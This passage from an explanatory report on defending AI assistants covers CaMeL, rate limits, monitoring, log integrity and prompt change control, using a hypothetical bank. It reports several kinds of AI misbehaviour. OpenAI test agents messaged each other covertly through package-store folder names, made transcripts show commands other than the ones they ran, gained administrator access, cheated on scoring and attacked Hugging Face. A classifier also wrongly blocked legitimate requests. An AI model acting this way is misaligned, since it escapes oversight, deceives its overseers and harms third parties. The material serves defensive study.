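| Property restricted | Change to the assistant | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy input | It reads amounts and dates, but no text written by outsiders | Help with payment references |
| B: private data | It answers general questions without opening accounts | Answers about their own charges |
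| C: changes and communication | It emails only the customer's address on file | Emails to an accountant or anyone else |

For most banks, the last option probably costs least. Meta makes a similar choice for a hypothetical travel assistant, which can read the web and has access to the user's private details but must ask before booking anything. It also can't visit web addresses it has constructed itself, because they could leak data.

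An agent can change its combination during a session if it does so in a safe order. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. Any injection it picked up while browsing is still in its context but can no longer make it send anything out.

The rule depends on the operator correctly judging what is trustworthy. Meta suggests that an email agent might read messages only from trusted senders such as close friends, but an attacker could take over a friend's account. Meta acknowledges that a user may approve an action blindly, and that the rule does not prevent lesser harms such as false information in an answer. Meta offers the rule as a supplement to least privilege and reports no experiments testing it.

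### CaMeL

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") controls individual pieces of data, so an agent can read untrusted text and still act. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. The privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

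Suppose the bank allows emails to other people, and a customer writes, "Email my accountant last month's charges. Her address is in her latest message." The privileged model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program:

```
message = get_latest_message(sender="accountant")
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", message)
charges = get_charges(month="last")
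send_email(to=address, body=charges)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one step at a time. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an address. If the message also contains an instruction to send last year's statements, that instruction has no effect because the program has no step for sending them.

Even with the work divided between two models, an injection could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the charges there. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in its name. Here, the label shows that the address came from an outsider's message. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the address against a policy the bank has written, such as "the recipient must be trusted". If the address fails, the system refuses or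 asks the customer for approval.

#### Benchmark results

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result on AgentDojo as eliminating nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests confirm the security benefit but show a much larger loss of task performance when the policies are active.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without CaMeL's policy checks. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the last column includes only those that did.

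| Model | Policy checks | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

The 38% figure comes from only 16 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 64%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from a broader test of an adapted version of CaMeL on all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and 629 attacks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of the harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Both papers promote competing designs, so their versions of CaMeL may not be the best possible.

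Separating the two models blocks many attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, Garby and colleagues found that the program for the task would never contain the action the attacker wanted. In one exception, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named. With policy checks off, this let an attack through once with each model.

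CaMeL can't help much when the user lets a document's content determine what the agent does. If she asks the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and an attacker has altered the file, the payment still follows her request exactly. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation worked this way, and its designers consider such cases out of scope. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when a user lets the content determine which action to take.

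#### Why CaMeL fails some harmless tasks

CaMeL fails some tasks for two reasons. First, the privileged model must write its program before anyone has seen the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program. Second, CaMeL needs a full description of what each tool returns, because the program has to process results that the privileged model never receives.

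This restriction affects stronger models less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policy checks in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, took part in the study.

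The other reason is the policies, and a better model may not help with those. If a policy forbids sending money to an account number that came from a file, no program can complete a task that requires it. In live use, the system could ask the customer to approve the payment, which would recover some tasks but cause more interruptions. Garby and colleagues' agent lets the program declare in advance which untrusted data is acceptable for a given step. With GPT-5.2 and checks on, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task that told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file.

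#### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's protection also depends on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter can miss some. For example, a program might set a value to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never labels the value as depending on the balance. A later step can then send out "yes" as public data, revealing that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL's retry mechanism runs outside the tracking. Each blocked attempt can reveal a little about a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

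Labels can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which every agent used CaMeL, and an injection still got through. One agent read the attacker's text as data, then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Their remedy sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the remedy. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, but these attacks were fixed in advance. The researchers point to a large public contest in which attackers had some success against every leading model tested.

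### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests the system accepts in a given time. OWASP recommends one limit for each user and another for all users together. The per-user limit slows down anyone who needs many attempts. The overall limit protects computing capacity and restricts attackers who spread their requests across many accounts.

If a rate limit allows 60 requests in each clock hour, a user can send 60 at 9:59 and 60 more at 10:00. A sliding window, which counts requests over the last 60 minutes, prevents this. The bank should base its limits on how customers normally behave and log every request that exceeds them. The limits should not slow down the fraud model, which has to score each payment as it happens.

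One message can lead an agent to make hundreds of tool calls, so limiting the number of messages is not enough. OWASP recommends separate caps on tool calls, outgoing requests and steps, with lower caps for agents that read untrusted content.

To estimate how far a limit delays an attack, divide the number of queries by the rate at which the attacker can send them:

time = queries ÷ (accounts × queries per account per minute).

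In OWASP's example, an attack needs 10,000 queries and each account is limited to one a minute. The attack takes 10,000 minutes from one account, which gives the operator almost a week to notice. An attacker who splits the queries evenly across 100 accounts finishes in 100 minutes.

An overall limit may not catch this. If the bank normally handles 700 requests a minute and caps the total at 1,000, the 100 accounts raise traffic only to 800. Making accounts hard to obtain, for example through identity checks, helps more, as does linking accounts that act together. Identity checks make it difficult to open 100 accounts at a bank, but a free chat service may require only an email address.

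Attacks differ greatly in how many queries they need. The table lists OWASP's estimates and the delay that a limit of one query a minute would cause a single account.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion without knowledge of the model | Thousands | About 17 hours per thousand |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | Roughly a tenth as many | Hours |
| Adversarial patch, a small local change to an input such as an image | Tens | Less than two hours |
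| Prompt injection refined by trial and error | Dozens to hundreds | From under an hour to most of a day |
| Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data | One or more | Almost none for a single record |
| Attack developed on a similar model | None before the attack itself | None |

Model extraction is harder to place in the table because the number of queries needed grows with the variety of inputs the model accepts. Copying a model with a narrow task may take far fewer queries than copying a general assistant.

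Rate limits do almost nothing to stop ready-made attacks, because someone else has already done the trial and error. They can also miss indirect injection, because the user's own request triggers it. The EchoLeak attacker had no access to Copilot and needed only to send one email, so any query limit would have counted only the employee's ordinary question.

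## How does monitoring detect attacks that no single request reveals?

Monitoring means recording how people and agents use a system and comparing those records across sessions, accounts and tools. A filter checks only one message at a time, and a rate limit only counts requests. Monitoring can detect an attack in which every request looks harmless, if the log contains the details that distinguish the attack from normal use.

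### What to log

Suppose Priya Shah complains that the bank's assistant emailed her March statement to a stranger. An investigator has to reconstruct the session from the log. The table applies OWASP's list of log contents to her case.

| Record | Use to the investigator |
|---|---|
| Customer, agent and session | Tells apart what Priya did and what the agent did for her |
| Time of each step | Puts events from different systems in order |
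| Input, including retrieved records | The instruction may have come from a payment reference |
| Output, and any changes a filter made to it | Separates the model's mistakes from the filter's |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and filter rules | The fault may have started with an update |
| Tool calls, with their parameters, target and any approval | Gives the address that received the statement |
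| Decisions by filters and permission checks | Identifies the check that should have stopped the email |

The chat software, the retrieval system and the email tool probably keep separate logs, so their records need a shared session number. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) lists fragmented logs among the barriers practitioners face. The report, which NIST published as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It collects the difficulties that experts described but does not measure how common each one is.

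Some agents keep a memory between sessions. An instruction that an attacker plants there in March might not take effect until May, so OWASP recommends logging every write to memory and who or what made it. It also suggests recording the agent's stated reasoning, where the model provides any, and comparing the stated plan with the actual tool calls. However, the stated reasoning may not match the model's actual reasoning.

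### Tamper-evident logs

An intruder may try to delete or alter the entries that record the intrusion. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it makes the change detectable. One common method links each entry to the one before it with a hash:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁),

where H is the function that computes the fixed-length code. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from that point on. The bank should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system that the intruder can't reach.

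OWASP also describes a signed receipt for each event. The signature covers the input, the output and the processing context, such as the model version, because the same input can produce different outputs and a signed output alone proves little. An independent service adds the time, so even someone who holds the signing key can't backdate a receipt.

These methods protect a log entry only after the software has written it. If an agent can interfere with that software, the methods will preserve any false entries that result. The bank should record tool calls in a component outside the agent's control, and ideally compare those records with the records of the system that received the calls.

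### Inputs unlike normal data

To flag unusual inputs, the software needs a measure of how far an input lies from normal. For text, it usually starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The simplest measure is the straight-line distance between a message's embedding and the average embedding of ordinary messages. This ignores how much each number normally varies and which numbers tend to vary together. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for both:

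D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Here x is the list of numbers for the new input, and μ is the average list for normal inputs. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a table of how much each number varies and how closely each pair varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, makes a difference count for less in a direction where normal inputs vary widely.

Suppose the bank measures the length of each question and reply in standard deviations from the average. Long questions usually get long replies, with a correlation of 0.9. In one session, both the question and the reply are 2 standard deviations longer than average. In another, the question is 2 standard deviations shorter and the reply 2 longer. Both sessions are about 2.8 units from the average in a straight line, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second. The second session is worth investigating, since a short question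 with a long reply could mean that someone is extracting data or wasting computing capacity.

With real embeddings, the bank has to set the threshold from its own traffic, as it would for a classifier. If the numbers in an embedding roughly follow a bell curve, the average of D² equals how many numbers it contains. A typical harmless message with a 768-number embedding would then have a distance of about 28, so a rule such as "flag anything beyond 3" would flag practically everything. The bank also has to estimate 295,296 values for Σ, which takes many messages, so shortening the embeddings first may help. Because customers ask about unrelated subjects, it usually makes more sense to measure the distance to the nearest group of messages, such as those about mortgages or lost cards, than to one overall average.

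The larger problem is that a rare input is often harmless. A message in Welsh or a pasted solicitor's letter may be far from the average. If the bank introduces a new fee, thousands of people may ask a question that nobody asked last month.

Attackers often make hostile inputs look normal, as with the EchoLeak email and most adversarial examples. Measuring an input's distance from normal inputs therefore works better against crude automated attacks, such as those that add strings of meaningless characters. Against other attacks, distance is more useful as one signal among several than as a reason to block a message.

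### Series of inputs from one source

An attacker searching for a weakness usually leaves a pattern across requests. Someone testing the bank's fraud model might make a series of payments that differ by only a few pounds. Someone refining a prompt injection might get twenty refusals in an hour, each for a slightly different wording. Monitoring software can compare each input with earlier ones from the same account and flag long runs of near-duplicates or refusals. It will also flag some innocent people, such as a customer who keeps rephrasing her question. OWASP treats detecting unusual inputs and detecting suspicious series of inputs as separate controls, and recommends combining their signals with those from rate limits, access checks and output filters.

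Volume is the easiest pattern to measure. Suppose accounts that use the bank's assistant average 40 queries a day, with a standard deviation of 12. An account that makes 1,000 queries is

(1,000 − 40) ÷ 12 = 80

standard deviations above the average, so it stands out at once. But if the attacker spreads the same 1,000 queries over 20 accounts, each makes 50, and

(50 − 40) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.8.

If daily query counts follow a bell curve, about one in five ordinary accounts makes at least 50 queries a day. Any threshold low enough to catch the attacker's accounts would therefore flag thousands of customers at a bank with 10,000 or more active accounts a day.

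Total traffic doesn't reveal the attack either. With 10,000 independent accounts, the daily total has a standard deviation of 1,200 queries, and the attacker's accounts add only 200 more queries than 20 ordinary accounts would.

The bank can detect the attack if it can link the accounts. Twenty ordinary accounts would make about 800 queries in total, with a standard deviation of 12 × √20, or about 54. A total of 1,000 is 3.7 standard deviations above 800, which would happen by chance in about one group in 10,000.

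The bank has to group accounts by something other than volume, because it could always find 20 busy accounts among thousands. Useful links include a shared payment card, device or network address, requests that arrive at the same moments, and prompts with nearly identical wording. Any one of these links can have an innocent explanation. For example, everyone in an office may share a network address. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the bank tested 10,000 groups a day, about one would reach 3.7 standard deviations by chance. An attacker with 100 accounts could make ten queries from each and stay well below the average, so the bank could detect the operation only from the timing, wording and account details.

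### The copying of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case of this kind. The company accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Their alleged purpose was distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid it in this case.

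| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

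The total works out at roughly 670 exchanges per account, or about 22 a day if spread over a month, which is well within the range of an ordinary user. Usage varied widely, though. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts must have averaged thousands of exchanges each. Even that may not look suspicious, because a business that builds Claude into its own software can easily send thousands of requests.

The prompts also looked harmless individually. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic recognised the pattern because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The developers bought access through resellers, who made detection harder. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with unrelated customers'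 requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has since built classifiers for these patterns and tools for finding coordinated accounts. It has also tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers.

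This evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and uses the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions but has not published the underlying data. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Even by Anthropic's account, the detection only partly succeeded, because the developers had already obtained millions of answers. Anthropic also does not say how many legitimate customers its detection tools flag, which another operator would need to know before copying the approach.

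### Drift in outputs and behaviour

Some attacks show up in what the system does rather than in what people send it. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or performance. To detect it, the operator chooses a measure, records its normal range, and checks whether recent values fall outside it.

For example, suppose the bank's assistant uses its email tool in 4% of 10,000 daily sessions. If sessions are independent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of

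√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points. A day on which the figure reaches 5% is therefore about five standard deviations above normal. A spreading prompt injection could cause this, but so could an update to the supplier's model or a new fee that makes customers ask for explanations in writing. A record of model and prompt versions helps staff distinguish these causes.

Gradual changes are harder to detect. If the bank recalculates "normal" every week, a slow increase gets absorbed into it and never triggers an alert. The bank can avoid this by also comparing activity with an older reference period. Workshop participants also told Rao and colleagues that they lacked agreed baselines and thresholds, and often had no correct answers to check a system's output against. The bank's fraud model has this last problem, because a payment it wrongly passes may look legitimate until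 a customer reports it weeks later.

For agents, the order of actions can matter more than how often each occurs. Reading a payment reference, opening a statement and emailing a new address may each be routine, but the three in succession resemble data theft. OWASP recommends alerts when an agent takes a sensitive action after retrieving outside content, when tool calls are repeatedly refused, and when agents communicate unexpectedly. It also recommends tracking totals across a whole chain of calls, so that an agent can't cause harm while staying below each individual limit.

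A baseline can also be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects monitoring. Rao and colleagues call such deceptive behaviour the main barrier specific to security monitoring.

### OpenAI's agents and their message board

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared access to a store of software packages. They began leaving messages for one another in its folder names, using only the permissions they already had for installing packages.

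METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to cheat the test's scoring. When the attack began on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined it. OWASP lists synchronised unusual activity of this kind as a sign of collusion between agents.

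OpenAI gave METR 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR estimates that these records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But the agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. All the substitutions METR found were small tests, although it could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those monitors rely on different records from the transcripts OpenAI supplied.

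METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the activity. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The agents continued to communicate |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning led responders to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
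| 5 July | After the package store failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual requests involving identities and access rights | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so the decisive alert came six days after it ended and 22 days after the first alert. OpenAI's tools had produced useful signals much earlier, but nobody connected them. The company acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The agents also used a shared credential, which makes it harder to trace an action in the store to one agent.

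Monitoring tools need protection too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and these agents had described their plans openly. OpenAI also points out that it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, so the incident is weak evidence of how often its commercial agents would behave this way.

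Hugging Face had a similar problem with its own alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it discovered the attack by using a language model to sort security signals and by correlating those signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the more detailed timeline released on 27 July acknowledges that several tools had raised signals during the attack, but that these were not given enough priority or combined. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. Blocked attempts are also evidence that someone is trying to get in, but Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that Hugging Face staff did not follow up numerous attempts that its defences blocked over several days.

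### From an alert to a response

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm could follow. A bank might use these steps, alone or together:

| Response | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | Weak evidence and limited harm | The activity continues until someone acts |
| Slow the account | A suspicious series of queries | Legitimate heavy users wait longer |
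| Restrict tools | An agent acting out of character | Customers lose some functions |
| Suspend the session or account | Strong evidence of an attack | A mistake locks out a customer, and an attacker may have other accounts |
| Revoke credentials | A stolen credential or a compromised agent | It fails if the attacker can create new ones |
| Roll back | An altered model, prompt or memory | It also removes legitimate changes |

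In Priya Shah's case, the bank should suspend the session and withdraw the email tool, but it has no reason to block her account, because she is the victim. It should also find the payment reference that carried the instruction, because the next session that retrieves it may follow the same instruction.

The controls that stop an agent have to work without its cooperation. OWASP recommends building them into the surrounding infrastructure, such as a control that cuts off the agent's network access. Responders also have to revoke anything an agent could use to create new credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to create a new administrator credential. Early the next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 parts of the store that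 agents had used for messages.

Before restoring an earlier state, staff should copy the logs, the agent's memory and the text it was working from, because the rollback can erase evidence. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, work it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. An operator that plans to investigate this way should choose and test such a model in advance.

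Many organisations have not decided what to do when an alert arrives. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that the plan was unclear once monitoring had found an anomaly. Under OpenAI's new rules, its system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Pausing by default will interrupt some harmless work, which is easier to accept in an internal test than in a service that customers depend on.

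### Alert fatigue

When attacks are rare, most alerts are false, and people who investigate repeated false alarms start dismissing alerts quickly, a problem called alert fatigue. Grouping related alerts often helps more than raising the thresholds, because twenty refusals in one session become a single case. OWASP also recommends attaching the severity, the relevant requests and a suggested next step to each alert, and reviewing the thresholds regularly. After an attack spread through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that high-severity signals page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

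Language models can sort alerts faster than people, but they make mistakes. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were too long for its staff to read in full. The model at first missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR found no case of deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Logs also contain text that attackers wrote, so a model that reads them can be manipulated by a prompt injection. A model that sorts alerts should therefore not have the authority to close serious ones or delete records.

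Cost limits what an operator can monitor, especially for agents that work for hours. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI over six days of investigation. NIST (2026) lists as open questions how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks. A reasonable compromise for the bank would be to run inexpensive checks on every session and reserve human review for severe alerts and a small random sample, which can reveal attacks that no automated rule detects.

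### The privacy cost

People tell a bank's assistant about debts, illnesses and divorces. A complete log of these conversations helps investigators, but it also attracts thieves and curious staff. Redacting entries reduces the risk without removing it. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity could identify a user even if the log refers to them only by an identifier that reveals nothing by itself. Privacy law and promises to business customers can also prevent operators from sharing logs, which makes it harder to detect an attacker who uses several companies' services.

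An operator can limit how much it stores by keeping different records for different periods. The bank might keep account numbers, times, tool calls and filter decisions for a year, but delete the text of ordinary conversations after 30 days. It could also study usage through summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does, but Rao and colleagues note that such tools give up some detail to protect privacy. A summary might show that questions about one subject had tripled without showing which accounts were responsible.

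Short retention makes slow attacks harder to reconstruct. The first message on the OpenAI agents' original board dates from 12 May, 68 days before the alert of 19 July. A 30-day retention rule would have deleted the text of that message before the alert. OWASP recommends suspending routine deletion of the relevant records once an investigation begins. This protects only the records that still exist, so the bank still has to account for slow attacks when it sets its normal retention period.

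## How are changes to prompts, filter rules and models kept under control?

Some of the odd behaviour that monitoring detects comes from the operator's own changes. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, tended to write at length. To shorten its answers in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, staff added a system prompt instruction that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

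One line of a prompt can alter behaviour as much as a code release because the model reads it with every request. The instruction was meant to control length, but it applied during every coding task, and nothing in its wording showed that quality would suffer. Changing a filter's threshold affects every message it checks. A new model version can change how the assistant responds to every existing instruction, even if nobody edits them.

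### What to control

The operator needs to control its whole configuration, meaning all the settings that shape the system's behaviour without retraining the model, along with the model version. For the bank's assistant, these are the main items:

| Item | Example of a change | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Keep replies under 100 words" | Replies leave out the conditions on a fee |
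| Model version and settings | The supplier replaces the model | The assistant sends emails more readily |
| Filter rules | A new exception for general facts about investing | Personal investment advice gets through |
| Thresholds | The input check blocks at 0.7 instead of 0.5 | The check misses more attacks |
| Blocklists and approved lists | The bank approves another image server | The server fetches content from other sites, as in EchoLeak |
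| Tool permissions | A read-only connector gains the ability to write | An injection can alter customer records |
| Retrieval sources | Staff add a folder of old leaflets | The assistant quotes fees that no longer apply |

A supplier can update a model without changing its name. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all under the same name. A bank that rents its model should therefore record the exact version and, if the supplier offers the option, choose a version that stays fixed until the bank decides to change it.

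OWASP recommends logging changes to prompts, model versions and safeguards alongside ordinary use, because an unexpected change may be a sign of an intrusion. An attacker who can edit a filter rule can make the filter allow content it would otherwise block.

### A change from proposal to record

Suppose customers complain that the bank's input check blocks harmless messages, and an engineer proposes raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. A careful change would go through these steps:

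1. **Version and owner.** The engineer saves the change as a new version of the whole configuration, with the reason for it and the name of the person responsible. Versioning the whole matters because a prompt that works with one model may work badly with the next.
2. **Review.** A second person approves the change, and the deployment software refuses anything without that approval. For a prompt, the reviewer should read the full text that the model will receive, since software often assembles it from several files.
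3. **Regression tests.** The bank runs the old and new versions on the same hostile and harmless inputs to find anything that has got worse. The hostile set should include attacks from past incidents, and the harmless set should come from real traffic. For a prompt, staff can also remove one line at a time and rerun the tests, a method called ablation, to learn what each line does.
4. **Small release.** The new version first handles 1% of traffic. The bank assigns whole accounts to it, so that nobody switches between versions in the middle of a conversation.
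5. **Comparison.** Staff compare blocked messages, complaints and tool use between the two groups.
6. **Rollback.** The old version stays ready, and the owner has decided in advance which results will bring it back.
7. **Audit record.** The bank keeps the change, its approval, the test results and the times of release and any rollback.

The small release provides almost no information about missed attacks. If the assistant receives a million requests and 100 of them are hostile, as in the earlier example, a 1% share contains 10,000 requests and about one attack. That is enough to measure wrongful blocks, but the bank has to rely on the regression tests for missed attacks.

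### Deciding on the new threshold

The tests give the following results, which are invented:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, of 1,000 | 940 | 890 |
| Attacks missed, of 1,000 | 60 | 110 |
| Harmless messages blocked, of 10,000 | 80 | 30 |

Someone in favour of the change could truthfully report that it cuts wrongful blocks by 63%. Someone against it could report, just as truthfully, that it increases missed attacks by 83%. To compare the two effects, the bank needs to know how common attacks are:

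wrongful blocks avoided per extra missed attack = (0.005 × harmless requests) ÷ (0.05 × hostile requests).

With 100 attacks in a million requests, the new threshold would miss about five more attacks and wrongly block about 5,000 fewer messages, or 1,000 fewer for each extra missed attack. With 10,000 attacks in a million, the bank would avoid only about ten wrongful blocks for each extra missed attack. The same test results could justify the change for one service and rule it out for another. The calculation also assumes that live attacks resemble those in the test set, which may be optimistic once attackers notice that the filter has become more lenient.

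Staff should also read the messages that the change affects. The classifier is the same, so these messages all score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the test contains only 100 of them, 50 hostile and 50 harmless. If most of the hostile ones try to misuse the email tool, the bank could keep the threshold at 0.5 whenever that tool is available and use 0.7 otherwise.

The engineer can supply these figures but should not make the decision alone. The customer service team deals with wrongful blocks and the security team deals with attacks, so they have reason to prefer different thresholds. The person accountable for the whole service, including both kinds of error, should decide. That person should consider the harm each error does and which other controls would stop an attack that the filter misses. The higher threshold is easier to defend if the email tool can write only to the customer's own address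 than if the filter is the only barrier.

Developers also make filters too strict. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge in reports of wrongful blocks after Anthropic updated a usage-policy classifier for that model. Such complaints can reveal kinds of harmless requests missing from a test set, but they don't establish the error rate.

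### Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. South Africa's government strongly denies the allegation. Nearly two days later, xAI said that an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy.

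xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the employee had circumvented it. IT-Online quotes the three measures that xAI announced: publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, adding checks so that employees can't change a prompt without review, and setting up a round-the-clock team to respond when automated systems miss a bad answer. The company did not explain how the employee had got past the review or why nobody noticed at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. It had also had a warning. In February, after Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, an xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

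Grok failed again two months after the reforms, for a different reason. On the night of 7 July, xAI updated code that helped produce Grok's instructions, and the update restored lines the company had stopped using. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

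xAI used ablations to trace the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and another told it not to fear offending people who are "politically correct". In a thread of extremist posts, these lines led Grok to continue in the same vein. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

The May reforms concentrated on employees who edit the prompt, but the July fault came from a code update. A reviewer who checked only the prompt file might have found nothing wrong. To catch this kind of fault, the operator has to test the assembled prompt after every code release, including those that aren't supposed to affect it.

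### The GPT-4o update

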